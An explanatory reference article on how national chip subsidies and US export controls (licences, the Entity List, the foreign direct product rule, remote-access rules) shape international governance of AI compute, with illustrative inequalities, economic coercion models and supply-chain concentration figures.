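# How national chip policies affect international control of AI computing power

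## AI chips, national chip policies and the ways to govern compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Many governments have national chip policies, which promote domestic chip production through subsidies, tariffs, purchasing rules and state ownership of chip firms. Some also practise compute governance, which means restricting who may buy AI chips, recording where the chips go or limiting their use.

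National chip policies and international controls on compute affect each other. A government can cut a rival off from chips only while the rival cannot make its own, which gives the rival a strong reason to build factories. A government with a successful chip industry has exports to protect and may refuse controls that would lose its firms their customers. A domestic chip industry can therefore make a state more willing to join international controls, more willing to reject them, or able to impose controls alone, depending largely on which step of production its firms occupy.

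### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers at Nvidia, the leading American designer, use specialised software to lay out its billions of transistors. Nvidia has no fab (a factory that makes chips), so it sends the finished design abroad.

The fab prints the design onto silicon by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. The next most capable machines, called immersion DUV, project deep ultraviolet light (DUV) through a film of water. ASML leads in these too, and its competitor is Nikon of Japan. ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands from subsystems that come from California and Connecticut (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025, *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*). This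 American content helps the US government claim a say over Dutch exports.

TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its fabs build chips in layers by repeatedly printing, etching and adding material, using tools from several countries, including those of Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that these numbers no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

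A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea are the leading suppliers, and Micron of the United States is the third large one. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan, and specialised assembly and test companies also do some.

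The finished units go into servers, which go into data centres, where thousands of chips work as one machine. Most AI developers rent this capacity. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the rental market outside China. At the start of the supply chain, China holds a large share of the raw materials, including rare earths.

Any of these steps can be a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut off everyone further down the supply chain. EUV lithography is the clearest example.

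### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that a government that wants to influence AI should start with hardware. They say compute has four properties that the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) lack or have to a lesser degree.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable. In 2023 Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A standard server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. A grid operator will notice such a load, and a satellite can photograph the building. But detection has gaps, because a cluster's owner could build underground, and a hall full of AI chips looks much like a hall full of ordinary servers from above.

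Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user from it. Nobody can cut off access to a published idea in this way. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Anyone with a copy could pass it on at no cost.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and multiply the count by each chip's performance. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second times the number of bits in the figures it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a November 2026 US rule on rented chips. The rule applies above a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. There is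 no comparable measure for talent. But TPP measures only capacity, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips and depends on ASML for EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues cite figures in which Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for the main type of data-centre AI chip. Newcomers cannot catch up quickly, since EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

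Concentration of supply differs from the other properties that make compute governable because it depends on how many countries make chips. If twenty countries made them, chips would still draw power, have a measurable speed and stop working when unplugged, but a few governments could no longer decide who gets them. National chip policy directly affects this concentration because its purpose is to add a producer where there was none.

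### Supplier controls and mutual limits

Compute governance between states takes two forms, supplier controls and mutual limits. Supplier controls are restrictions that states selling chips or chipmaking tools impose on a buyer without the buyer's agreement. The main example is the American limits on sales to China. Under a mutual limit, states that could build advanced AI would each agree to restrict their own compute and let the others check, much as in an arms-control treaty.

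Supplier controls and mutual limits both need monitoring, but for different reasons. Under a supplier control, the seller must watch for diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a user or country that is not allowed to have it. The buyer has made no commitments and will not help find missing chips, so the seller must rely on its exporters, on intermediaries in third countries and perhaps on location verification, a technical check of where a chip is (for instance, by timing its replies to known servers). Parties to a mutual limit could admit inspectors, but each would need good evidence that the other had no hidden stock of chips. Sastry and colleagues note that successful arms-control agreements have often depended on this kind of verification, and they outline an international registry of AI chips as one way to provide it.

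A domestic chip industry makes both tasks harder. Chips made and used in the same country don't cross a border, so foreign suppliers can't refuse to sell them and customs offices don't record them. If countries agreed to a mutual limit, inspectors would have to start counting chips at the fab.

### Licences, blacklists and the foreign direct product rule

The United States has built the most elaborate supplier controls, and three legal instruments do most of the work.

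An export licence is a permit for a particular sale or set of sales. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, which includes AI chips based on their measured performance. An exporter checks whether the product is on the list, where it is going, who will use it and what for. If a rule covers that combination, the exporter applies to the bureau, which approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. The bureau's review policy for each class of goods matters as much as the list. The bureau refuses nearly every application under a presumption of denial, but approves some under case-by-case review. The journalist Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the Trump administration was allowing H200 sales to Chinese customers case by case. The department can make such a change without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new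 congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, and a later administration can reverse it just as easily.

Until November 2026 the bureau required licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it also required them for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries that require a licence, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have an American parent company.

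The same rule covers remote access, the use of chips over a network from another country, usually by renting them. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than the 12 million TPP to companies from the restricted countries. The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council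 directed and wrote the rule.

The bureau's Entity List is a trade blacklist that names specific companies and institutions, including Huawei. Anyone who wants to sell them goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, which the bureau will usually refuse. Listing lets the government block sales to one buyer without blocking sales to a whole country, but a listed company can get around it by setting up or using another firm that the bureau has not yet named.

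Neither instrument would achieve much if it covered only goods leaving American ports, since the chips come from Taiwan. The United States therefore uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over goods made abroad with US technology. The rule applies if a product is made using American software or technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. When both conditions are met, a Taiwanese fab needs a US licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to China, even though no part of the transaction takes place in the United States. The claim has force because Washington could cut the fab off from American tools and software that it cannot easily do without.

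The Bureau of Industry and Security first combined these instruments against China's AI sector on 7 October 2022. It barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations and strictly controlled the tools and software for making advanced chips. The 2022 limits covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower links, for the Chinese market. On 17 October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test. This change came in one of three rules listed in The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions*. Another, the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking tools, and the third added names to the Entity List. The bureau said it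 aimed to restrict China's ability "to both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture advanced chips".

Two later rules moved the controls further up the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) expanded the range of foreign-made goods that the United States claims authority to control. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January, covers fabs and packaging firms that work for outside designers. These firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for instance because the bureau has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to do so, as Morrison Foerster explains. That rule also kept the worldwide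 scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### What governments pay to make chips at home

National chip policy uses older and simpler tools. Grants and tax credits cover part of the cost of a fab. Tariffs make foreign chips more expensive. Purchasing rules require public bodies, or companies under state influence, to buy from domestic chipmakers. Governments can also own shares in chip firms.

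The October 2026 version of *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) gives totals for four large programmes. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 commits $52.7 billion to manufacturing and research. The European Union aims to raise over €43 billion under its own Chips Act. India has put ₹76,000 crore, about $10 billion, into its Semicon India programme. China gave the third phase of its national chip investment fund 344 billion yuan of state capital, about $47.5 billion at the May 2024 exchange rate. In addition to these four, Japan's government announced in November 2024 more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030.

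These sums measure different things. The European figure is a target that depends on private money and national budgets, whereas the Chinese one is capital for buying stakes in companies. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the EU and the United States had each "provided" $50 billion, which overstated both contributions. An announced total shows how much a government wants a chip industry, but it is a poor guide to how many AI chips that industry will produce.

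When one country subsidises an industry, others also tend to do so. Hashimzade and Sun model two countries, each with one firm whose product gains value as more customers adopt it. Each government can subsidise its own firm's research. In equilibrium both do, and when one government increases its support, the other has more incentive to follow. They see the same pattern in the sequence of American, European and Chinese commitments. However, the model leaves out security motives, which for chips may well explain the sequence better than the economics does.

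### Measures since October 2022

Congress may soon write part of the American controls into statute. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking exported chips, the AI Overwatch Act with limits on chip sales and Congress's say over them, and the MATCH Act with chipmaking tools from allied countries. Their sponsors want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Beijing objected as early as July 2026, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move an escalation of the technology rivalry.

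The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By November the Senate's version contained all three bills, and the Trump administration had commented on them without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to enter the final package. When Eastland reported this the next day, the negotiators had not released the text, both chambers still had to pass it, and the president still had to sign it.

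| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Bars sales of leading AI chips to China and restricts chipmaking tools |
| 23 July 2023 | Japanese trade ministry | Requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools |
| 1 August 2023 | Chinese commerce ministry | Requires licences for gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch government | Requires licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines |
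| 17 October 2023 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Tightens the 2022 limits on chips and tools and extends the Entity List |
| May 2024 | Chinese government | Sets up the third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan |
| 5 December 2024 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Extends the foreign direct product rule |
| 16 January 2025 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Makes fabs and packaging firms check the designers they work for |
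| May 2025 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Drops the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan of January 2025, before enforcing it |
| January 2026 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case review |
| 19 November 2026 | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Restricts remote access and adds five countries to the licence requirement |
| 3 December 2026 | US congressional leaders | Clear the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts for the defence bill; not yet law on 4 December |

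## When restricting exports or building at home pays

Whether a state benefits from withholding AI chips or chipmaking tools from a rival, or the rival benefits from making its own, depends on what the other side does. Two inequalities, devised for this reference and using hypothetical numbers, illustrate this.

### The supplier's choice

A supplier state gains from restricting exports if

v(1 − r) + P > π

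Here v is the value the state puts on the buyer going without the goods, and r is the share of the goods the buyer can replace, either by making them itself or through replacement sales (sales by another supplier that fill the gap). P is the penalty a stronger state would impose for refusing to join a control, and π is the profit the supplier's firms lose.

Suppose a leading state has v = 100 and π = 30, and nobody can punish it, so P = 0. If the buyer can replace nothing, the control is worth 100 to the leader and costs it 30 in lost profit. If the buyer can replace half, the control is worth 50, which is still more than it costs. The leader should restrict as long as r, the share the buyer can replace, is below 0.7. Above that, the lost profit exceeds the value of the control.

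An ally whose firms also sell to the buyer may feel less threatened. Suppose it has v = 20 and the same π = 30. Without outside pressure, it would never restrict, because even a perfect control would be worth only 20. Now suppose the leader threatens it with a penalty of 15. At r = 0.2, the ally compares 16 + 15 = 31 with 30 and joins. At r = 0.5, it compares 10 + 15 = 25 with 30 and leaves. To keep the ally in, the leader would need a penalty above 14 at r = 0.2 and above 20 at r = 0.5, so holding a coalition together takes a larger penalty as the buyer finds replacements.

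An ally that drops its control can also make the leader's control not worth keeping. At r = 0.5 the leader still gains from its control, but if the ally's renewed sales raise r to 0.75, the control is worth 25 and costs 30, so the leader should drop it too. How much one ally matters depends on what it sells. If the buyer could get the same product from the leader, the ally's departure can be enough to make the control fail. An ally that sells a part nobody else makes, as the Netherlands does with EUV machines, can keep r low almost by itself by restricting sales.

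### The buyer's choice

A buyer state gains from making its own chips if

qD > K + c

Here q is the chance that foreign suppliers stop selling, D is the loss if they do, K is the cost of building the industry, and c is the cost of using chips worse than the foreign ones.

With D = 100, K = 20 and c = 10, building pays once q exceeds 0.3. Suppose the buyer first estimates q at 0.2. Its expected loss is 20, less than the 30 that building would cost, so it keeps importing. Then the supplier announces a control on some chips, and the buyer raises its estimate to 0.5. Its expected loss is now 50, so it builds.

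A few years later, the buyer has built its fabs. K now covers only upkeep and expansion, and has fallen to 5. The engineers have had practice and the chips are better, so c has also fallen to 5. The buyer will now keep building until q drops to 0.1. If the supplier relaxes its control and q returns to 0.2, the buyer will keep building rather than return to its old dependence on the supplier, even though it would not have started building at 0.2.

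Since q is an expectation, a supplier can raise it without restricting anything, through a threat, a draft bill or its treatment of another country. Once the buyer builds, r goes up, which reduces what the supplier can gain from a control. A leader that restricts exports therefore gets a large effect now but a smaller one later. That can be worthwhile if the next few years of AI development matter more than the ones after. If they don't, the leader may do better by selling and keeping the buyer dependent. Much of the disagreement over chip controls is about which years matter more, and arithmetic cannot settle that.

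### How trade turns into power

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies a similar interaction in a full mathematical model with one dominant state, called the hegemon, and many smaller ones. In its main example, finance, banks in each smaller country can use the hegemon's international payment system, a domestic system or a mixture. The international system becomes more productive as more banks around the world use it, while a domestic system gains only from its domestic users.

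Events unfold in three stages. Every government begins by setting taxes and subsidies on its own firms. The dominant state then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the bank must pay a sum or change what it buys, or else lose access to the international system. Last come production and consumption. A bank accepts the offer if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is what it earns with access, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and V₀ is what it would earn without access. The most that the dominant state can demand is therefore V − V₀. Clayton and colleagues define its power as that gap.

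Integration raises what a bank earns inside the international system and lowers what it could earn outside it. Suppose a bank earns 80 when everyone in its country uses the domestic system. After the country joins the international system, the bank earns 110. But the domestic system has lost its users and decayed, so the bank would earn only 60 if it had to go back. The dominant state can now demand up to 50. If it takes the full amount, the bank keeps 60, compared with the 80 it earned before its country joined.

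The dominant state has reasons to speed up this process. In the model, it encourages foreign firms to use its service, as a planner seeking the world's welfare would. Unlike that planner, it also discourages alternatives in those firms' home countries. It may subsidise its exports, because cheap exports keep foreign industries too small to replace them. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China could find this worthwhile in manufacturing. The same reasoning supports selling AI chips to a rival to keep the rival's own chipmakers small.

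Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had already described this kind of power in a 2019 article, using the term "weaponized interdependence" for governments' use of global economic networks to coerce others. The networks matter because they let a state exert pressure through firms other than its own. In the general version of the model, the dominant state can also threaten to cut a target off from foreign firms that buy the dominant state's inputs, which is how the foreign direct product rule works.

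The model describes coercion, in which the target can keep its access by meeting a demand, so it fits some chip policies better than others. American pressure on allied toolmakers is coercion in this sense. With the October 2022 controls, however, the United States aimed to deny China advanced chips and named no concession that would restore the sales. A buyer has reason to prepare for either policy, but only a state that wants obedience has to keep supplying those who obey.

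### Why the last few per cent matter most

Clayton and colleagues also derive a measure of power from trade data. At its core is the rise in the price of a country's imports of some input when the dominant state withholds its share of them. If that share is ω, the price rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers, with low values for goods that are hard to replace. The economists use σ = 6 for goods and non-financial services, and σ = 1.78 for finance. With those values the formula gives the following factors.

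| Share of imports withheld | Goods and non-financial services | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | about 370 |

Controlling half the supply gives little power, even in finance. The factor rises steeply as control nears 100%, and much faster when the input is hard to replace. It is infinite for a complete monopoly, a case the economists exclude. The full measure also depends on how much the target spends on the input and how far it can switch to domestic supply.

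Using 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues estimate that finance is an important source of American power and that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The United States and its partners often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a country imports. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent would greatly reduce their power, the economists argue, even if China became the new supplier. China would gain less power than they lost, because a tenth of the market would give it little influence over other countries.

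The economists did not estimate the power that comes from chips, and their data combine all goods. But EUV machines have one seller and no equivalent, so they would fall on the steepest part of any such curve. The supplier's inequality above doesn't capture this steepness, because v(1 − r) falls in a straight line. In the economists' formula, a control weakens most with the first few per cent that a buyer can replace. A government trying to protect itself would then gain more from a second source for one critical tool than from a complete domestic industry. Clayton and colleagues conclude more generally that a country can gain much of its economic security by diversifying a few key inputs, while leaving most of its trade unchanged.

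The lesson applies less strongly to China because the estimates treat each target as a small economy whose purchases do not affect world prices. A modest new supplier could meet a small country's needs, but a country that wants hundreds of thousands of AI chips would soon exhaust that supplier's capacity.

### Too much self-protection

In the model, governments have a reason to intervene even if firms can see the danger themselves, because each firm is too small to affect the overall outcome. A bank that switches to the international system ignores the harm it does to the domestic one, so the country becomes dependent even though no bank chose that. The government can take this harm into account. It also knows that the dominant state will take the whole gap between V and V₀, leaving the bank with V₀ however large V becomes, so the government tries to raise V₀.

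In the basic version of the model, the government does this by subsidising the domestic system and banning the foreign one. In the example above, the ban returns the bank to 80, which is more than the 60 it would keep under coercion. Every other government reasons the same way, so countries leave the international system and the dominant state loses its power. The smaller countries all end up worse off than if no state could coerce them, because they could then have kept sharing the better system.

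The harm spreads because each government ignores the effect of its exit on those that stay. When one country leaves, the shared system loses users and becomes less valuable, so the next country has less to lose by leaving. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They describe complete fragmentation as an extreme outcome of the simple version of their model. In the general version, countries protect themselves by relying less on whatever the dominant state controls, though they don't always abandon it completely.

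Chipmaking has some of the same features. A fab has huge fixed costs, so orders that move from TSMC to a national champion make chips more expensive at both. AI chips also become more useful as more programmers write software for them. If each large economy builds its own industry, each pays more for chips that are probably worse. But the model also implies that where an input has no such economies of scale and the country's choices do not affect prices, the best protective policy is to do nothing, because intervening cannot improve its firms' fallback. Subsidizing a production step that any country could enter cheaply would therefore add little security.

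### When a promise of restraint pays

If a dominant state drives foreign firms out of its network, it can no longer threaten to cut them off. It can therefore gain by committing to limit what it takes from them. Clayton and colleagues suppose that the state promises to take only a fixed fraction μ of V, what a foreign firm earns with access, so that it takes T = μV.

If μ is 0.1, the bank that earns 110 with access keeps 99 and the dominant state takes 11. The bank would earn only 80 behind a ban, so its government lets it use the international system. Without the promise, the dominant state would have received nothing. If μ were 0.4, the bank would keep only 66, and its government would go back to the ban. A promise to take nothing would also earn the dominant state nothing, so the best promise lies in between. The economists prove that if μ is small enough, the dominant state and all the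 others do better than under full fragmentation. They interpret international bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as commitments that served the United States by making other countries willing to depend on it.

A promise to keep selling works by lowering q in the buyer's inequality. The promise only has to bring q below 0.3 if the buyer hasn't built anything yet, but it has to bring q below 0.1 once the fabs exist, which takes far more trust. American chip policy gives a buyer little reason for that trust, since each administration can rewrite the licensing policy. Clayton and colleagues think economic threats may have surged recently partly because governments, under both Xi and Trump, are less committed to earlier rules.

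Restraint does not help a state that wants a buyer to have fewer AI chips. Such a state cannot promise continued sales, as one seeking money or influence could, because the sales are what it is trying to stop. At most, it can promise to keep the control narrow, so that the buyer has less reason to replace everything else it buys from that state.

### Pressure on a firm or on its government

The penalty P in the supplier's inequality stands for pressure on an allied government, but the leader could instead press the ally's firms directly. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with lithography as an example of this choice. To block sales of advanced lithography tools to China, the United States can press ASML to stop selling them or press the Dutch government to impose export controls on ASML.

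In their model, a small country has two industries. One depends entirely on an input from the dominant state. The other can also use an alternative, perhaps from a geopolitical rival. The dominant state wants that industry to stop using the alternative, which works better as more firms adopt it, as a telecommunications system might.

The dominant state benefits from pressing firms rather than a government because each firm considers only its own costs. When one firm gives up the alternative, the alternative becomes less attractive to the others, so the state can demand more of them. The firms give in one by one to demands they might have resisted together. A government would consider the combined effect and hold out for better terms.

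Pressing the government instead lets the dominant state combine its threats. Suppose the country would lose 40 if its dependent industry were cut off, 10 if the other industry were cut off, and 30 if it gave up the alternative. Firms in the second industry would refuse to comply, because a threatened loss of 10 is too small to move them. The government would make them comply, because it faces a combined loss of 50. According to Clayton and colleagues, the dominant state should prefer to press the government when its direct hold on the relevant firms is weak or when it badly wants the alternative gone, and the firms when its hold on them is strong or when the alternative depends heavily on having many users.

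The model only partly fits ASML. The firm relies on American subsystems, which gives Washington strong direct leverage over it and favours pressing the firm. But ASML is one large company with no smaller Dutch rivals in lithography, so Washington largely loses the advantage of dealing with firms that ignore their effect on each other. Pressing The Hague would also let Washington bring in issues unrelated to chips, such as tariffs on other Dutch goods. In addition, the model assumes that the government stays passive while a foreign power coerces its firms, and the economists admit that this assumption matters.

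### Dependence against revenue

A state has its own reasons to care about the profit π that chip companies earn. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a test for whether a good is "strategic", a word that officials often apply by instinct. The test multiplies three factors: how important the good is, how far private firms neglect its wider costs and benefits, and how far those costs and benefits fall on one nation and not its rivals. If any factor is zero, the good is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can make or buy them easily, so they need no attention from the top of government.

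Chips qualify as strategic goods in two ways. One is dependency, which arises when a good has few suppliers and few substitutes, so that an adversary could cut it off. Ding and Dafoe give the example of nitrates in the First World War. Germany needed them for explosives, but Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply and the British navy blockaded the route. They list integrated circuits since 1980 as a modern case. A company that buys foreign chips does not bear the full national cost of a cutoff, so the state may have to pay K.

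The other is cumulative advantage. In some industries, scale, long investments or learning by doing make entry so hard that whoever leads tends to stay ahead. Semiconductors often appear on lists of these industries. A state with a lead wants to keep it and has to spend money to do so.

The two motives can conflict. A state can exploit a rival's dependency by withholding exports, but Ding and Dafoe observe that export restrictions often hamper a country's own innovation system from "running faster". Chip designers spend heavily on each generation before selling any of it, and sales to a large market help pay for the next one. Lost sales can also give a foreign competitor its first dependable customers.

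Counting lost research makes π in the supplier's inequality larger than the chip companies' accounts suggest. If the leader loses 30 in profit and the research that profit would have funded is worth another 30, then π is 60, and the control is worthwhile only while r is below 0.4, rather than 0.7 as before. The size of this correction depends on how much a firm would have spent on research even without the profit. A company that can already sell every chip it makes to other customers loses little profit or research.

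### A negotiation between language models

There are few historical cases of controls on AI chips, so some researchers have used simulations to study whether the two sides could negotiate a settlement. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had language models play 13 actors affected by the October 2022 controls. These included the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI companies, as well as TSMC, the foreign toolmakers, the European Union, India and Taiwan. Each agent received a record of its actor's past behaviour and interests.

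The agents first argued about the controls for ten rounds and rarely changed position. They did so in 1 of 370 opportunities with one language model and in 13 of 390 with another. Commercial actors on both sides wanted looser thresholds, while the American political actors wanted wider controls, so the agents did not divide by nationality. The agents for the Chinese government and Taiwan preferred to keep the controls as they were, because the Chinese government could use them to justify self-reliance and Taiwan benefited as long as its fabs remained indispensable.

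In another version, agents could propose joint projects and commit to them. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, none of which paired an American actor with a Chinese one. Instead, they pooled money for two rival chip industries. When Le and colleagues told each agent to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Some of the resulting deals created a class of less advanced chips with mutual checks or traded market access for an end to retaliation, but none covered the most advanced chips.

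This is very little evidence about how states behave. Changing the instruction raised the crossings from none to half, and the researchers call the contrast "a property of the instruction". The models' training data reached into about 2024, so they may have been repeating what newspapers reported after the 2022 controls. The agents' records came from public sources, which capture lobbying and official statements better than private talks. In the wider study, splitting the problem among agents did not improve prediction either. A single model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting whether a policy would help or harm each one, against 0.65 for separate agents. The simulation is useful for generating possible deals for people to examine, but it cannot show how likely Beijing or Washington would be to accept one.

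### What the inequalities leave out

Both inequalities treat a state as one decision-maker with known preferences. The political economist Frieden (2026) objects to this approach in *Comment*, a response to another paper by the same three economists. He argues that outsiders cannot infer a government's geopolitical goals from its statements or actions, because both may be bargaining moves. Outsiders therefore cannot observe v directly. A government that says it will accept any loss to keep chips from a rival may mean it, or may be seeking larger concessions in return for giving way.

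Domestic politics also determines who bears the losses. A control is credible only if the government can withstand pressure from the companies that lose sales. Frieden notes that the goods most important to a target (high v) may also be the most profitable for exporters (high π), in which case companies will lobby hardest against the strongest controls. In the target country, outside pressure may fail because it hurts people who have no say over the policy in question, and it may even help those who do. For example, a ministry that runs a chip subsidy can more easily defend its budget while foreign suppliers are threatening to stop selling.

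The thresholds understate the importance of uncertainty. A leader that believes r is 0.5 expects to gain 50 from a control that costs 30. If r is really 0.75, it gains only 25 and may not discover its mistake for years. The terms also change in response to policy. Frieden recalls that shortages led Nazi Germany to invent substitutes for rubber and opium, so a control can create the replacement that defeats it. The buyer must spend K on an industry that may fail, long before it learns whether it needed to. Multiplying D by q leaves out the fear of a disaster, which can lead a cautious government to build even when q is well below the threshold.

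A leader also has several buyers, and when it restricts sales to one, the others may revise their own q. Suppose that five more countries face the same costs as the buyer above, and that a control aimed at someone else raises each country's q from 0.2 to 0.35. All five now start building at home, and the leader loses sales that its π did not include. A narrow control with published criteria should raise their q less than one that officials can extend overnight. Finally, both inequalities concern one-sided decisions. A state considering a mutual limit would also value the other side's restraint, which neither inequality includes.

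## Subsidies, tariffs and the number of states that control supply

How much a buyer can replace after a cutoff depends on how many other suppliers exist. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies the total by 10,000. Two examples:

Four equal firms: 10,000 × (0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 2,500

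One firm with 90 per cent, the rest ignored: 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain, with values as of July 2026. The last column is calculated from the index by division.

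| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

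Most debate about monopoly in AI concerns the companies that develop models, whose market is the least concentrated in the table. Competition authorities could act in that market, but they cannot create a second maker of EUV machines by reviewing mergers. Akimitsu concludes that governments will instead use export controls and industrial policy to compete for control of the concentrated steps.

The figures vary in quality. The index leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that the sources group together, so it slightly understates concentration. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and excludes customers who buy directly. Cloud revenue is used as a proxy for installed computing power. The score for EUV follows from defining the market as a product that only ASML makes. Akimitsu gives no index for making the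 most advanced processors, only a 92 per cent share for Taiwan. That share comes from a 2021 report, published before TSMC's fab in Arizona began production.

A high score also doesn't measure how hard it would be for a new supplier to enter. The index usually counts firms, but governments decide on export controls. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the published figures imply that the two smaller ones each have about 21 or 22 per cent of the market. Two of the three, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Counting by home country gives South Korea nearly 80 per cent and the United States the rest, which raises the index from 4,174 to about 6,600.

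The difference is greater for the development of leading models. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 by developer in 2025 and 5,539 by country in the first seven months of 2026. The country figure is higher because almost all the developers are American or Chinese. EUV lithography shows the opposite pattern, because it has one supplier but both the Dutch and American governments can block sales.

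### Where a new fab goes

A new fab can lower the index considerably without helping a state that is under export controls. If Taiwan makes 92 per cent of advanced processors and the index leaves out all other producers, the score is 8,464. If new American fabs then take over 30 of those percentage points, the score falls to 4,744, but a Chinese buyer can get no more chips than before, as long as Taiwan and the United States apply the same controls.

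Suppose instead that China builds an independent supply chain and takes 10 percentage points from Taiwan. The index falls only to 6,824, a much smaller change than in the American case. But if China wants a fifth of the world's output, it can now meet half of its demand itself, so r in the supplier's inequality rises from 0 to 0.5 and the control loses half its value.

China would become a chip supplier outside all existing controls only if its supply chain were independent. A Chinese fab that relies on Dutch machines and American spare parts is still exposed to a cutoff. With an independent supply chain, China could also sell chips to other countries that Washington wants to restrict.

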